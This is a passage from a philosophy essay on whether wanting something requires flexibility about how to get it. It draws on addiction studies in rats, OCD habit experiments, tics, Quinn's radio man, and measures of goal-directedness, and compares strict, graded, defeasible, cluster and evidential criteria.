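As a group, the resistant rats kept pressing despite occasional shocks, and also when they had just had plenty of cocaine. The males that cut back had also seemed to press out of habit at first, but after the shocks their pressing depended on cocaine's value. So habits don't always make an animal rigid, and Jones and colleagues think resistant rats have trouble regaining control over their habits.

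The relationship was modest, however. The correlation between resisting shock and later pressing when sated was 0.43 in females and 0.35 in males, though the correlation in males was not quite statistically significant. Some resistant rats pressed less when they were sated, so their persistence probably reflected a strong want. Similar correlations appeared in rats that worked for food, so a drug isn't needed to produce this pattern.

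A dose of cocaine might also increase a rat's desire for the drug instead of satisfying it. When Singer and colleagues gave their rats infusions after a period without cocaine, the rats pressed the taking lever more. Perhaps some of the resistant rats in the later experiment pressed because they wanted another dose. The test seems to detect habits to some extent, since Jones's group had previously found that damage to the dorsolateral striatum made rats press less after receiving cocaine, as it does with food. But the test may not distinguish a habit from a renewed craving in every rat.

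### When the cue itself becomes attractive

Craving comes closest to using a fixed means in sign-tracking, in which an animal approaches a signal for a reward instead of the place where the reward will arrive. The pigeons that pecked at a light and so lost their food were sign-tracking. Robinson and Berridge mention a human parallel in drug users who "chase ghosts", for example by looking for pebbles that resemble pieces of the drug. They also report that a signal followed by a reward only half the time can attract rats more than one always followed by a reward. This would be strange if the rats approached the signal to get the reward, because the less reliable signal is a worse guide to it.

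Approaching the signal can't be a rigid means of getting the reward if it isn't a means of getting it at all. Robinson and Berridge think the animal comes to "want" the signal itself. The flexibility criterion would then require that the animal can vary how it gets to the signal. Some rats can do more than approach a signal. Singer and colleagues' rats, for instance, pressed a lever to turn on a light that had accompanied cocaine.

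Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which researchers stimulated part of the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, when rats came near an electrified rod. Rats normally avoid such a rod after one or two shocks, but these rats kept coming back to touch it. They also climbed over a barrier to reach it, so they passed a simple version of James's test while pursuing something that only hurt them.

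It is also unclear how much sign-tracking contributes to addiction. In *Sign- and goal-tracking score does not correlate with addiction-like behavior*, Pohořalá, Enkel and colleagues (2021) found no correlation between rats' tendency to sign-track and how addicted they seemed after long-term cocaine use, although other studies had suggested a link. Sign-tracking may better explain why a cue distracts someone on the way to a drug than how they find the drug.

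### Between compulsion and choice

Holton and Berridge place addiction between compulsion and choice. Matthen cites their view that addicts crave drugs without liking them and may see nothing good in them. Robinson and Berridge develop the idea of a "motivational compulsion", which works by changing what a person chooses, unlike the wind in Aristotle's example, which carries a person somewhere whatever they choose. Starving people's desire for food is a familiar example of such a compulsion. They may resist it several times, but few could resist every time they saw food.

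This fits evidence that addicted people can respond to incentives. Henden (2012), in *Addictive actions*, describes a treatment program that gave cocaine users vouchers for modest goods, such as movie passes, when their urine tests were clean. About 70 percent stayed abstinent for the first five weeks, compared with fewer than 20 percent of those who received traditional counseling. An addicted person's end may therefore be less fixed than it appears, since small rewards can help them give it up, at least for a time.

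Henden still regards addiction as compulsive. He thinks an addictive action belongs to a habit that the person would find extremely hard to break, even with an effort that would be enough for most people. He uses "habit" more broadly than psychologists do, and denies that compulsive acts have to follow a fixed routine. Kleptomaniacs, for instance, can be quite resourceful. An addict's impulse may amount to "do drugs now!", which leaves open how to do it.

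Henden calls this impulse an inclination rather than a desire, because he thinks desiring something involves seeing it favorably. An addict can have the inclination without seeing anything good about the drug. Matthen similarly doubts that the cravings Holton and Berridge describe are desires. He thinks a desire gives a person a reason to act, and on some theories a person can't have a reason to pursue something they see nothing good in.

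If Henden and Matthen are right, some addicts pursue drugs flexibly without desiring them. The criterion allows this, as it does for the person who turns on radios. If they are wrong and craving is a kind of desire, people try to satisfy it by many different means. Either way, drug craving is not an example of desire without flexibility.

Action-based theorists can also resist Henden's distinction. Suppose an addict's usual dealer is in jail. A drug cue may trigger the impulse to take drugs, but the addict still needs to work out who else might sell them. On the belief version, an impulse counts as a desire if it leads someone to do whatever they believe will get them the drug, even if they don't think well of the drug.

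Scientists still debate how habit and compulsion are related. In *Does compulsion explain addiction?*, Andreas Heinz's group argued that a shift toward habit need not lead to compulsion. They also questioned any strict division between habitual and goal-directed behavior, because the brain areas involved overlap. In *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction*, Ersche (2024) objected that the group had emphasized the differences between addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder and neglected the similarities. The group continued the debate in *Habitual Drug Intake Is Hard to Change* (Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues, 2025). Both sides accept that drug taking can be habitual. Someone who always rolls a joint the same way after dinner may still find a new supplier when the old one moves away.

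The evidence that might still count against the criterion comes mainly from animals with one well-practiced response, especially Jones and colleagues' resistant rats. These rats had only one seeking lever, so their persistence doesn't show whether they would have used another route to cocaine. An experimenter could find out by disabling that lever and adding a second one that provided cocaine without shocks. A rat that kept pressing the first lever, but eagerly took cocaine when offered it, would be a better candidate for a want without flexibility. It would be convincing only if the rat also failed to learn any other way of getting cocaine. Singer and colleagues' rats suggest that many rats would switch levers, although those rats had spent weeks learning that the way to get cocaine changed every day.

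## Rituals, tics and urges to perform one particular act

People who feel driven to wash their hands may find that only washing will do, whereas people who crave a drug will usually take it from any dealer. Repeated washing and checking are typical compulsions in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). People with OCD often recognize their compulsions as excessive, and they also have obsessions, which are distressing thoughts that keep returning. Some repeat an act, such as closing a drawer, until it feels "just right". People with tics feel driven to make simpler movements or sounds, such as blinking or clearing the throat. All of these people may seem to want something badly while doing the same thing about it every time.

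### What a person might want from washing

Suppose Ruth washes her hands whenever she touches a door handle. She always uses her bathroom basin and soaps each finger five times, starting with the left thumb. She may want clean hands, or relief from the anxiety she feels until she washes, or simply to wash in exactly this way. Her behavior on an ordinary day fits all three wants, but they can lead to different actions when something changes.

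| Change | If she wants clean hands | If she wants relief | If she wants to wash in this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| The water is off, but she has disinfectant gel | Uses the gel | Uses the gel if she expects it to calm her | Looks for water elsewhere |
| A nurse cleans her hands thoroughly | Doesn't wash | Doesn't wash if she feels calm | Still washes |
| A sedative removes her anxiety | Still washes | Doesn't wash | Still washes |
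| The phone interrupts her at the fourth finger | Finishes the remaining fingers | Does whatever will calm her | Starts again from the thumb, if the routine has to be unbroken |

Now suppose the water is off and Ruth ignores the gel. If she wants clean hands and knows the gel would clean them, she is rigid about means, like the person turning the wrong key. If she wants relief, she may ignore the gel because she expects it to leave her anxious. She would then be rigid only if she also ignored things she expected to calm her. If she wants to carry out her routine, ignoring the gel isn't inflexible, because using gel isn't a way of carrying out that routine.

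Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder who wash compulsively say they know that washing has little effect on whether they will catch the illness they fear, according to *Disruption in the Balance Between Goal-Directed Behavior and Habit Learning* (2011), a study by Claire Gillan's group. The study suggests that patients may be insensitive to the direct results of their acts, such as clean hands, but still sensitive to a broader goal, such as relief.

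People with OCD also seek relief in different ways. In *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder*, Gillan and Robbins (2014) mention patients who seemed to have obsessions without compulsions but turned out to perform mental rituals and ask others for reassurance. So if Ruth wants relief, she may be more flexible than her washing suggests.

### When the act is the end

If Ruth wants to wash in exactly this way and for no further purpose, no other means can replace the washing, because it isn't a means to anything. The lack of alternatives follows from what she wants, so we can't infer from it how rigid she is. Many ordinary wants are similar. Someone who wants to swim in the sea can't satisfy that want in a bath, but we wouldn't call them inflexible for refusing the bath.

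The swimmer can still go to the coast by train or by car, and Ruth can look for another basin. So an agent who wants to perform a particular act can be very flexible about how to get into a position to perform it. The flexibility criterion can apply to these preparations, even though it can't sensibly require a substitute for the act.

A tic leaves less room for flexibility, because blinking takes no equipment and almost no preparation. But a man who felt he had to blink might remove tape from his eyelid. He might also wait until a meeting was over, since many people with tics can hold them back for a while. If he would do nothing about the tape and could never hold back, he would lack even this flexibility, and it would be hard to explain why his blinking expressed a want and a hiccup didn't.

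This defense of the criterion would be too easy if it let us say that the person at the locked door wants only to turn that particular key, or that the snapper wants only to flick its tongue. Any rigid agent would then have a want that its behavior suited perfectly, and no behavior could show that an agent was rigid about means.

To avoid this, we again need independent evidence of what the agent wants. One good test is to provide the outcome they supposedly want without the act. If a neighbor opens the door from inside and the person drops the key and walks in, they wanted to get in. If they stay outside turning the key, wanting to get in doesn't seem to explain why they turn it. The nurse who cleans Ruth's hands for her provides the same test.

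### Whether compulsions are habits

I have assumed so far that Ruth's washing expresses some want, but according to the habit theory of OCD, it may not. Gillan and Robbins argue that patients want to stop and broadly understand what their acts achieve, but can't control responses that situations have come to trigger. According to the rival cognitive account, patients perform compulsions on purpose, to prevent something bad or to get relief, because of mistaken beliefs or exaggerated fears.

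A 2011 study by Gillan's group compared 21 patients with 30 healthy people. Participants saw a picture of a fruit on a closed box and learned which of two keys would open the box. The right key revealed another fruit inside and earned points. Later, 20 people from each group learned that two of the fruits inside would now lose them points. They then saw the boxes in rapid succession and had to keep opening all except the two that contained those fruits.

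Patients and healthy people both responded to roughly three-quarters of the boxes that still earned points. But patients also responded to 64 percent of the boxes that lost them points, compared with 40 percent for healthy people. Patients with more severe symptoms found it harder to respond selectively.

However, the patients also knew less about which fruit was in which box. They averaged 0.78 out of 2 on this, compared with 1.43 for healthy people, although they remembered the correct keys about as well. One patient said, "My hands knew what to do", but found the fruits inside much harder to remember. As with Schwabe and Wolf's stressed students, a missing belief could explain some of the mistakes.

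The group's next experiment largely avoided this problem. In *Enhanced avoidance habits in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2014), Gillan, Morein-Zamir and colleagues trained 25 patients and 25 healthy people to avoid shocks, then disconnected the electrode on one wrist. De Wit and colleagues later used the same task.

After three training trials with each signal, both groups could hold back unnecessary responses. De Wit and colleagues recount that after another 30, the patients made more unnecessary responses than the healthy people. The groups did not differ in how well they knew what the signals meant or in how strongly they expected a shock. This fits the idea that the patients had formed stronger habits, since they apparently knew that responding was useless.

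*Functional Neuroimaging of Avoidance Habits in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (2015) reports a version of the task with 37 other patients and 33 healthy people, who all had 40 training trials with each signal. The patients again made more unnecessary responses on average. But only 15 of the 37 made any, even though a single response was enough to count as a habit. So not everyone with OCD tends to form habits in this task.

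It is also possible that some of the 15 were acting on a want. Suppose a patient thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the disconnected electrode could still deliver a shock, and finds a shock 100 times as bad as moving her foot. Doing nothing is then, on average, 0.02 × 100 = 2 times as bad as moving her foot. She can believe that a shock is very unlikely and still move her foot to avoid one.

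Some patients in the 2014 study did say they thought they could still be shocked, though moments earlier they had rated this as very unlikely. Gillan and Robbins suggest that these patients were trying to make sense of a habit. They propose that obsessions could develop in the same way, with a person who feels compelled to clean concluding that she must be afraid of contamination. If they are right, Ruth's sincere statement that she washes to avoid germs could be an explanation she came to after she began washing. But they acknowledge that they collected these comments in an exploratory way, and a patient who pressed because of a small remaining risk might have said the same thing.

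Later studies give the habit theory mixed support. In *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* (2019), Vaghi, Cardinal and colleagues changed how much a response affected the outcome, rather than what the outcome was worth. According to *Opening new vistas on obsessive-compulsive disorder with the observing response task*, patients adjusted poorly even though they reported noticing that their responses now made less difference. *Motivation and value influences* (2015), which used a task with monetary gains and losses, found stronger habit learning in OCD for gains but not for losses. This fits the theory poorly, because compulsions in OCD are usually attempts to avoid something.

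Anxiety and low mood may also explain part of the connection. Sallie, Casero and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping affective pathways to compulsion*, trained 443 adults without psychiatric diagnoses to press keys to avoid a scream or a scraping noise, then made one of the sounds much quieter. People who kept responding to the signal for the quieter sound tended to be more anxious and depressed, and this accounted for the link between persistence and obsessive-compulsive symptoms. However, *Neural mechanisms underlying cognitive inflexibility in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, a 2026 review, describes evidence that weaker model-based learning is associated with compulsive behavior and intrusive thoughts rather than with anxiety and depression.

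Even if people with OCD rely more on habits, this may not cause their compulsions. *An Integrative Model for Understanding Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reports a criticism by Kalanthroff and colleagues that this reliance could instead result from anxiety or from constantly suppressing intrusive thoughts. These experiments also tested responses that patients had just learned in a laboratory, not the rituals they perform at home. A general tendency to form habits doesn't explain why Ruth repeats her washing rather than some other routine, such as making tea.

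Ruth's washing may persist partly because it prevents her from learning that she doesn't need it. If she always washes after touching a door handle, she never experiences staying well without washing. In exposure with response prevention, a common treatment, patients face a trigger without performing the ritual. In *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model*, researchers gave rats a similar treatment after either 8 or 20 days of learning to avoid a shock. Afterwards, 37 percent of the rats trained for 8 days still persistently avoided the signal, compared with 75 percent of those trained for 20 days. Longer treatment prevented the harmful effects of the extra training.

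If Ruth washes only out of habit, no desire drives the washing, so it is not an example of wanting without flexibility. She may still want clean hands and pursue that goal sensibly when nothing triggers the ritual.

### Urges and familiar acts

People acting from habit often feel nothing in particular, but many of the patients in the shock experiments felt an urge to respond. In the 2015 study, patients with stronger urges made more unnecessary responses (a correlation of 0.67). Gillan and Robbins think that strong habits may produce such urges. They quote George Eliot's *Silas Marner* on repeating a trivial movement "until the repetition has bred a want, which is incipient habit".

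If repetition can create a want to perform an act, outcome devaluation may not detect it. Disconnecting the electrode removes the need to avoid a shock, but it would not remove a want to press the pedal for its own sake. A patient who kept pressing could be acting on that want, although the experimenter would classify the pressing as a habit. A better test would make the act itself more or less attractive, or offer an alternative to it.

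Banca, Herrojo Ruiz and colleagues (2024), in *Action sequence learning, habits, and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, came close to doing this. They asked 32 patients and 33 healthy people to practice two sequences of finger movements on a phone every day for a month. Both groups learned to perform the sequences automatically. They then chose between familiar and new sequences. When money was at stake, both groups took account of what each sequence paid. But when the sequences differed in physical effort, the patients clearly preferred the familiar ones, especially if they had more compulsive symptoms.

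Banca and colleagues suggest that these patients had come to value the familiar act itself. The patients had also practiced more than the healthy participants, and those with the strongest preference reported some relief from their symptoms after the study. Their choices took account of money, which a simple link between a picture and a finger movement would not explain. More plausibly, they wanted to perform the familiar sequence, which they could do in only one way, but not enough to ignore what the alternatives paid.

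Teckentrup, Fox and colleagues (2026) studied urges in daily life in *Experience sampling reveals habitual and transdiagnostic properties of compulsivity*. For six weeks, 179 people answered questions on their phones three times a day about one of their own compulsions. Of these, 63 tracked behaviors typical of OCD, and the others tracked binge eating or phone checking. People reported more compulsive behavior when they reported stronger urges, and this association was about three times as strong as the one between compulsive behavior and obsessive thoughts. Urges also predicted compulsions five hours later, but obsessive thoughts did not.

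The prediction over five hours was weak (standardized coefficient 0.09). The stronger association is less surprising because the questions about urges and behavior covered the same two hours, and people who have just spent an hour cleaning are likely to recall an urge to clean.

Teckentrup and colleagues think their results suggest a habit-like mechanism. The results are evidence against the idea that compulsions are mainly a response to distressing thoughts. But an urge to wash could itself be a desire to wash, so the results don't show that people perform compulsions without wanting to.

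Tics raise the same question in a simpler form. Many people with tics feel an uncomfortable sensation, or premonitory urge, that builds before the tic and fades after it. Suppose a man feels this sensation in his eyelids before he blinks. If a cold cloth removed both the sensation and his need to blink, it would seem that he had wanted relief, and blinking was one way to get it. If he still felt he had to blink after the sensation was gone, he may have wanted to make that movement.

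The urge may also be only part of a desire. Carruthers argues in *Pleasure and Desire* that to desire something is to represent an act or outcome in a way that has pleasure built into it. A desire also includes an automatic urge to move, which leads to action unless the person suppresses it. When people make decisions, the pleasure, not the urge, combines with their beliefs about means. On this view, a bare urge to blink should be inflexible, because it lacks the part of desire that guides planning. But if the man looks forward to the relief of blinking, he may have both parts.

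### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn imagines being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees to be off. He doesn't do this to hear music or the news, or to avoid silence, and he feels no anxiety or discomfort that turning on a radio would relieve. Quinn can't see how this state could give him any reason to turn on a radio, even if doing so had no downside.

Quinn was arguing against the view that desiring to do something gives a person a reason to do it. If the radio man has a desire but no reason to act on it, then desire alone is not enough for a reason. A defender of the view can reply either that his state is not a desire or that it does give him a reason. Whether the state is a desire and whether it gives him a reason are separate questions, and only the first bears on the flexibility criterion.

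To support calling the radio man's urge a desire, Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, quotes a definition by Robert Stalnaker that closely matches the belief version of the action-based theory. Whether the radio man fits the definition depends on what he does when turning the knob doesn't work, which the example leaves open. Suppose he finds a radio unplugged. If he plugs it in, replaces a fuse and borrows batteries from next door, he is doing what he believes will turn it on. If he just twists the dead knob and walks away, his behavior looks more like a tic or the stutter that the belief version was meant to exclude.

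Turning the radio on for him would show whether he cares about the act or its result. If he is content to find it playing, he seems to want radios to be on. If he switches it off so that he can switch it on again, he seems to want to perform the act.

Some philosophers would deny that the radio man desires anything, however resourceful he is. Galen Strawson would, because he ties desire to feeling rather than to action. Carruthers's account also seems to exclude the radio man, because the prospect of turning on a radio gives him no pleasure. A defender of action-based theories can reply that people often go to the dentist without looking forward to it, and we don't conclude that they have no desire to go. But someone who goes to the dentist usually wants healthy teeth, whereas the radio man has no further goal that could explain his behavior.

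Heathwood thinks that "desire" has two senses. He takes an example from Justin Gosling, who imagines longing for a walk in the country but going to comfort a depressed friend instead. Gosling can truthfully say that he didn't want to visit his friend, because the prospect didn't appeal to him. In another sense he must have wanted to, since he freely chose to go. The radio man desires to turn on radios in this second, behavioral sense, but doing so doesn't appeal to him. If there are two senses, both sides may be right about him.

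People who say that the radio man's state gives him a reason can point out that we often treat a want as reason enough when there is no reason not to act on it. Someone who feels like taking the longer path home doesn't need to justify it. But the longer path presumably appeals to them in some way. If nothing about a playing radio appeals to the radio man, telling him about another silent radio upstairs hardly seems to do him a favor. Heathwood likewise argues that satisfying a merely behavioral desire doesn't benefit the person who has it.

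If resisting the urge makes him miserable, he does have a reason to turn on the radio, but it comes from his misery, and he has just as much reason to take a pill that would remove the urge. Ruth may be in the same position. She can have a good reason to wash in order to calm down, while agreeing that soaping each finger five times has no merit. If she found the routine appealing in itself, she might have a further reason to carry it out.

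Quinn's argument that the radio man has no reason to act doesn't settle whether the man has a desire. He may have a desire but no reason, if only desires involving felt attraction give people reasons, or he may have neither.

Neither version of the radio man is a clear counterexample to the flexibility criterion. The one who borrows batteries is flexible, whether or not he has a desire. The one who only twists the knob is inflexible but feels no attraction to what he is doing, so there is little reason to say he desires it. A better candidate would be someone who longed for the radio to be on and was delighted when a friend plugged it in, but who could only ever respond to a silent radio by twisting its knob.

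## Strict, graded or defeasible: which criterion survives the cases

Someone who longs for a silent radio to play but can only twist its knob may or may not refute the flexibility criterion, depending on how much the criterion claims. Let us say that an agent is flexible about an outcome if it would find another way of getting it when one way fails. There are then at least five claims that a defender could make:

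- Strict: an agent desires an outcome only if it is flexible about that outcome, given the body and abilities it actually has.
- Graded: the more flexible an agent is about an outcome, the more fully it counts as desiring it.
- Defeasible: an agent that desires an outcome is flexible about it unless some specific factor interferes.
- Cluster: flexibility is one of several typical marks of desire, and an agent desires an outcome if it has enough of them, whether or not flexibility is among them.
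- Evidential: flexibility is a good sign of desire but no part of what desire is.

Under the strict version, we can imagine a prisoner in a cell with a second door, because changing the cell doesn't change him, but we can't imagine a paralyzed patient with working limbs. Someone who does that is treating the paralysis as an interference, and is therefore already using the defeasible version.

The evidential version relies on a distinction that Okasha draws in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022). The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a process is goal-directed if an evolved program controls it. The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that nobody can observe the program, so people must be judging by something else. Okasha replies that Nagel confused what makes a process goal-directed with how people can tell that it is. Similarly, a doctor may recognize measles by the rash, but what makes it measles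 is a virus. If flexibility is only evidence of desire, as the rash is of measles, then a desire without flexibility is no more paradoxical than measles without a rash. We would still need to know what makes something a desire.

### Why degrees and exceptions are different

The graded and defeasible versions are easy to confuse because both treat the strict version as too demanding, but degrees are different from exceptions. Tallness comes in degrees but has no exceptions, since nobody is tall despite being short. "Birds can fly" has exceptions that don't involve degrees. A sparrow with a broken wing can't fly, but it is no less a bird.

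The graded version implies that a patient who wakes during surgery, paralyzed by a muscle relaxant, barely wants the surgeon to stop, if she wants it at all, although she wants it desperately. On the defeasible version, she still has the desire, and the drug explains why she can't act on it. The graded version does better with a fly-catcher that has two or three ways of catching flies, because it implies that the animal wants flies to some extent. The defeasible version doesn't allow for such intermediate cases.

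A criterion on which desire requires only a little flexibility is still strict, even if flexibility comes in degrees, because it only lowers the threshold. The paralyzed patient is a counterexample to this version too, since she has no flexibility at all.

A defender could combine the graded and defeasible criteria and say that an agent is flexible to the extent that it desires something, unless something interferes. This may be the most plausible form of the criterion, but it has the problems of both, since it needs a way to measure flexibility and a way to identify interference.

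### A simple score

One way to measure an agent's flexibility is to list the n relevant obstacles and count the k it would get round, which gives a score of k/n.

This follows David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's proposal about dispositions in *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008). Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, explains its appeal with their example of a sturdy concrete block that isn't fragile, even though it would break if it landed on one corner at exactly the right angle. Similarly, a crystal glass is still fragile even if it would survive being dropped in one odd way. An object's fragility depends on how many of the possible drops would break it, which also explains how one thing can be more fragile than another. In the same way, an agent may be very flexible even if one freak obstacle would defeat it.

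Suppose three dogs, Bess, Otto and Pip, want the food in a bowl in the kitchen. Their owner thinks of ten obstacles, five on the way to the kitchen, such as a chair in the passage or a low gate, and five at the bowl, such as a lid or an upturned box.

| Dog | Obstacles overcome on the way (out of 5) | Obstacles overcome at the bowl (out of 5) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bess | 3 | 5 | 8/10 = 0.8 |
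| Otto | 5 | 1 | 6/10 = 0.6 |
| Pip | 1 | 0 | 1/10 = 0.1 |

Bess seems more flexible than Otto, but the ranking depends on which obstacles the owner thought of. With only the obstacles on the way, Otto would have scored 1.0 and Bess 0.6. With only the obstacles at the bowl, Bess would have scored 1.0 and Otto 0.2. Neither list is wrong, so there may be no answer to which dog is more flexible about getting food.

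The score also depends on how finely the owner divides the obstacles. Pip's one success is walking round the chair. If the chair could stand in ten places, and the owner counts each as a separate obstacle, there are 19 obstacles and Pip gets round ten of them. His score rises from 0.1 to 0.53, although his abilities haven't changed. If the owner tried to avoid this by giving more weight to obstacles the dogs are likely to meet, Pip would count as more flexible whenever the family left more chairs in the passage.

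Vetter also raises a difficulty about chance. Suppose Otto clears the gate 99 times out of 100. On the standard account of "would" statements, "Otto would get over the gate" is true only if he gets over it in all the nearest possible situations, so one unlucky stumble could make it false. Vetter's solution for dispositions is to count complete possible situations instead of kinds of situation. Otto would then get credit for almost all the situations that involve a gate. But there are infinitely many complete situations, which makes it even harder to say which ones belong on the list.

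The score also doesn't measure how much a dog wants the food. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually call one desire stronger than another if, all else being equal, the agent would act on the first when only one of them could be satisfied. Suppose Pip hasn't eaten for two days and would leave a walk, a ball or his owner for the bowl, whereas Bess has just had dinner and would leave the bowl for a walk. Pip wants the food much more than Bess does, but his score is an eighth of hers.

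The strength of a dog's desire can still affect its score. Bess may not bother with the lid when she is nearly full, though she knows how to remove it. A dog can therefore score low because it lacks ability or because it lacks interest, and only a lack of ability is a lack of flexibility. To compare the dogs' abilities, the owner would have to test them when they are equally hungry.

### Published measures of goal-directedness

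Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, avoid lists of obstacles by measuring how agents move. Their measure of persistence is the share of an agent's moves that take it toward the goal, corrected for chance:

> P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

N is the number of moves, G is the number that go toward the goal, and R is the share that would go toward it if the agent moved at random. If six moves out of ten go toward the goal and R is 0.5, persistence is (0.6 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.2. An agent that always moves toward the goal scores 1, and an agent that moves at random scores 0.

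Their measure of plasticity is 1/S, where S is the length added to the agent's path by each extra unit of distance between the start and the goal. An agent that always heads straight for the goal has an S of 1 and a plasticity of 1. If each extra centimeter of distance adds two centimeters to the path, plasticity is 0.5. This measures efficiency, which is narrower than plasticity in the usual sense.

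Lee and McShea applied both measures to *E. coli* bacteria swimming toward a chemical that attracts them and to a person using one finger to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate. The person did this 40 times, with the heat source in different places.

| | Persistence | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | About 0.04 in most of the channel | 0.714 or 0.502 |
| Person | 0.08 to 0.47 at moderate distances | 0.176 |

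A persistence of 0.04 means that only about 52 percent of the bacteria's moves went toward the chemical. Yet the bacteria scored higher on plasticity than the person, who had to search for the heat until the finger was about ten centimeters away, close enough to feel it. Lee and McShea give this comparison little weight because the two tasks were so different. They also don't propose a score above which something has a goal.

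Lee and McShea measured the bacteria's paths to two different finishing lines, which gave two figures for plasticity. They describe their choice of the first line as arbitrary, so the figures depend on the researchers' choices, as the dogs' scores depended on the owner's list. The researchers also have to know where the goal is before they can calculate anything, so their method can measure how well an agent pursues a given goal but not identify which goal it has. They expect the method to be hard to apply to human desires.

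Lee and McShea's results suggest that goal-directedness is more than one quantity. They imagine someone who works at a goal constantly but takes tiny, inefficient steps, and someone else who mostly ignores it but makes great progress in rare bursts. The first is persistent but not plastic, in their sense, and the second is the reverse. Averaging the two measures would make these people look alike.

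Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* describes agency along five dimensions instead of reducing it to a single number: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality, which is the ability to act for reasons. The account is mainly for comparing AI systems but also covers animals and people. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help. On this account, people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, lack efficacy but do well on the other four dimensions.

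This is more informative than Lee and McShea's formula, which gives no result for an agent that makes no moves, because N is then zero. It also separates efficacy from flexibility. The patient who spells with blinks can get a window opened in several ways, but all of them depend on other people.

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton 2025) rates agents on seven dimensions, including representation, expectation and learning. It gives low ratings to a sponge larva, which can swim toward light and find somewhere to settle but can't plan. Neither account lists flexibility as a separate dimension. This seems right, because an agent may be inflexible because it lacks any one of several abilities. The fly-catcher lacks limbs, while someone who keeps turning the wrong key has working limbs but fails to learn.

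However, these profiles describe agents, not their desires. The same person may be resourceful about getting coffee but helpless when faced with a silent radio, so a theory of desire needs a separate profile for each thing someone might want.

### Desire as a cluster of marks

In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000), Eric Schwitzgebel argued that to believe something is to match, closely enough, the pattern of dispositions that people associate with that belief. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012), he extended the account to attitudes in general, which he compared to personality traits. An extravert typically enjoys parties, talks a lot and likes meeting new people, but someone can be an extravert without doing all of these.

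Schwitzgebel (2024), in *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing*, describes the dispositions involved in wanting his daughter to do well in school. Some concern behavior, such as encouraging her and not interrupting her homework. Others concern experience, such as feeling pleased when she succeeds and anxious when she doesn't seem to be working. The rest concern thought, such as making plans and rejecting incompatible desires. All of them hold only when other things are equal, so the desire doesn't require him to encourage her to do her homework while the house is on fire.

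The person who longs for the radio to play has most of the dispositions that concern experience but very few that concern behavior. On a cluster account, this person may well want the radio to play. Such an account also allows for cases in between. Schwitzgebel describes a dieter who feels an urge to eat a chocolate cake, and perhaps eats it, but sincerely plans to avoid it. He thinks we can describe the dieter's mixture of dispositions without deciding whether the dieter really wants the cake.

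Schwitzgebel also recognizes excuses. If Joe believes there is beer in his fridge but doesn't tell a thirsty guest because speaking would set off a bomb, his silence doesn't count against his having the belief. Physical incapacity is another excuse, and Schwitzgebel applies it to Strawson's weather watchers, who can't act but still have the relevant experiences and thoughts. The defeasible version also allows excuses, but it requires one for every inflexible desire, whereas a cluster account can accept a desire that is inflexible without an excuse, provided enough of the other marks are present.

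How many marks of desire are enough for an agent to count as wanting something, and how much each mark counts, depend partly on why we are asking. An anesthetist who wants to know whether a patient wanted the operation to stop will care most about what the patient felt, whereas a dog trainer may care only about what the dog will do. Schwitzgebel considers this an advantage because it lets people adapt their descriptions to their needs. But it also means that there may be no fact about whether flexibility is an essential mark, since its importance would vary with the context.

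Schwitzgebel calls his account of attitudes superficial because it identifies an attitude with a pattern in what people do, feel and think. In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore (2023) contrasts it with deep accounts, which identify a belief with whatever causes the pattern. The same choice arises for desire. If Janet's desire for a mango is the pattern, then going to the store when the fridge is empty is part of that desire. If her desire is the cause of the pattern, going to the store is one of its effects, and she could have the same desire even if something blocked that effect.

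### How the versions treat the cases

The table applies the five versions to six cases. The strict and defeasible versions state only a necessary condition, so they can rule out a desire or allow it, but they can't show that it exists. I assume the fly-catcher would keep its tongue in if flies began to taste revolting or were out of its reach.

| Case | Strict | Graded | Defeasible | Cluster | Evidential |
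|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly-catcher with only a tongue wants flies | Rules it out | Slightly at most | Rules it out, as nothing interferes | Yes, with enough other marks | Undecided without other evidence |
| Patient awake but paralyzed wants the surgeon to stop | Rules it out | Hardly at all | Allows it, as a drug interferes | Yes | Her later report can show it |
| Pigeon that pecks away its food wants food | Allows it, as it can get food in other ways | To a large extent | Allows it | Yes | Its other ways of feeding are evidence |
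| Runner reaching for her shoes wants to run on an injured knee | Rules it out | Hardly at all | Rules it out | No | The reaching is not evidence |
| Addict seeking a new dealer wants the drug | Allows it | Very fully | Allows it | Yes, or in between if nothing about it appeals | Strong evidence |
| Ruth wants to wash in exactly one way | Allows it, if she would look for another basin | To some extent | Allows it, if she would look for another basin | Yes, if she also feels drawn to it | Offering her clean hands without the washing would help to decide |

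The versions largely agree about the pigeon, the runner, the addict and Ruth. In these cases the agent either doesn't want the outcome or can pursue it in more than one way. The versions disagree about the patient and the fly-catcher.

The patient alone refutes the strict version, because she is a real person who can say afterwards what she wanted. She also refutes the graded version, unless that version includes an exception for interference.

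The fly-catcher is a harder case for the defeasible version, because its sensitivity to whether flies are worth having and within reach suggests that it wants them. A defender might answer that having only a tongue is an interference, like the patient's drug. But removing the drug leaves the same patient, whereas giving the fly-catcher legs for leaping would produce a different animal, which might not know how to use them.

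A better answer is to count the fly-catcher's sensitivity as a kind of flexibility. It can then want flies even under the strict criterion. So which kind of flexibility the criterion requires matters at least as much as whether it is strict or defeasible. The paralyzed patient lacks both kinds, so the criterion still needs an exception for her.

### Whether a criterion with exceptions can fail

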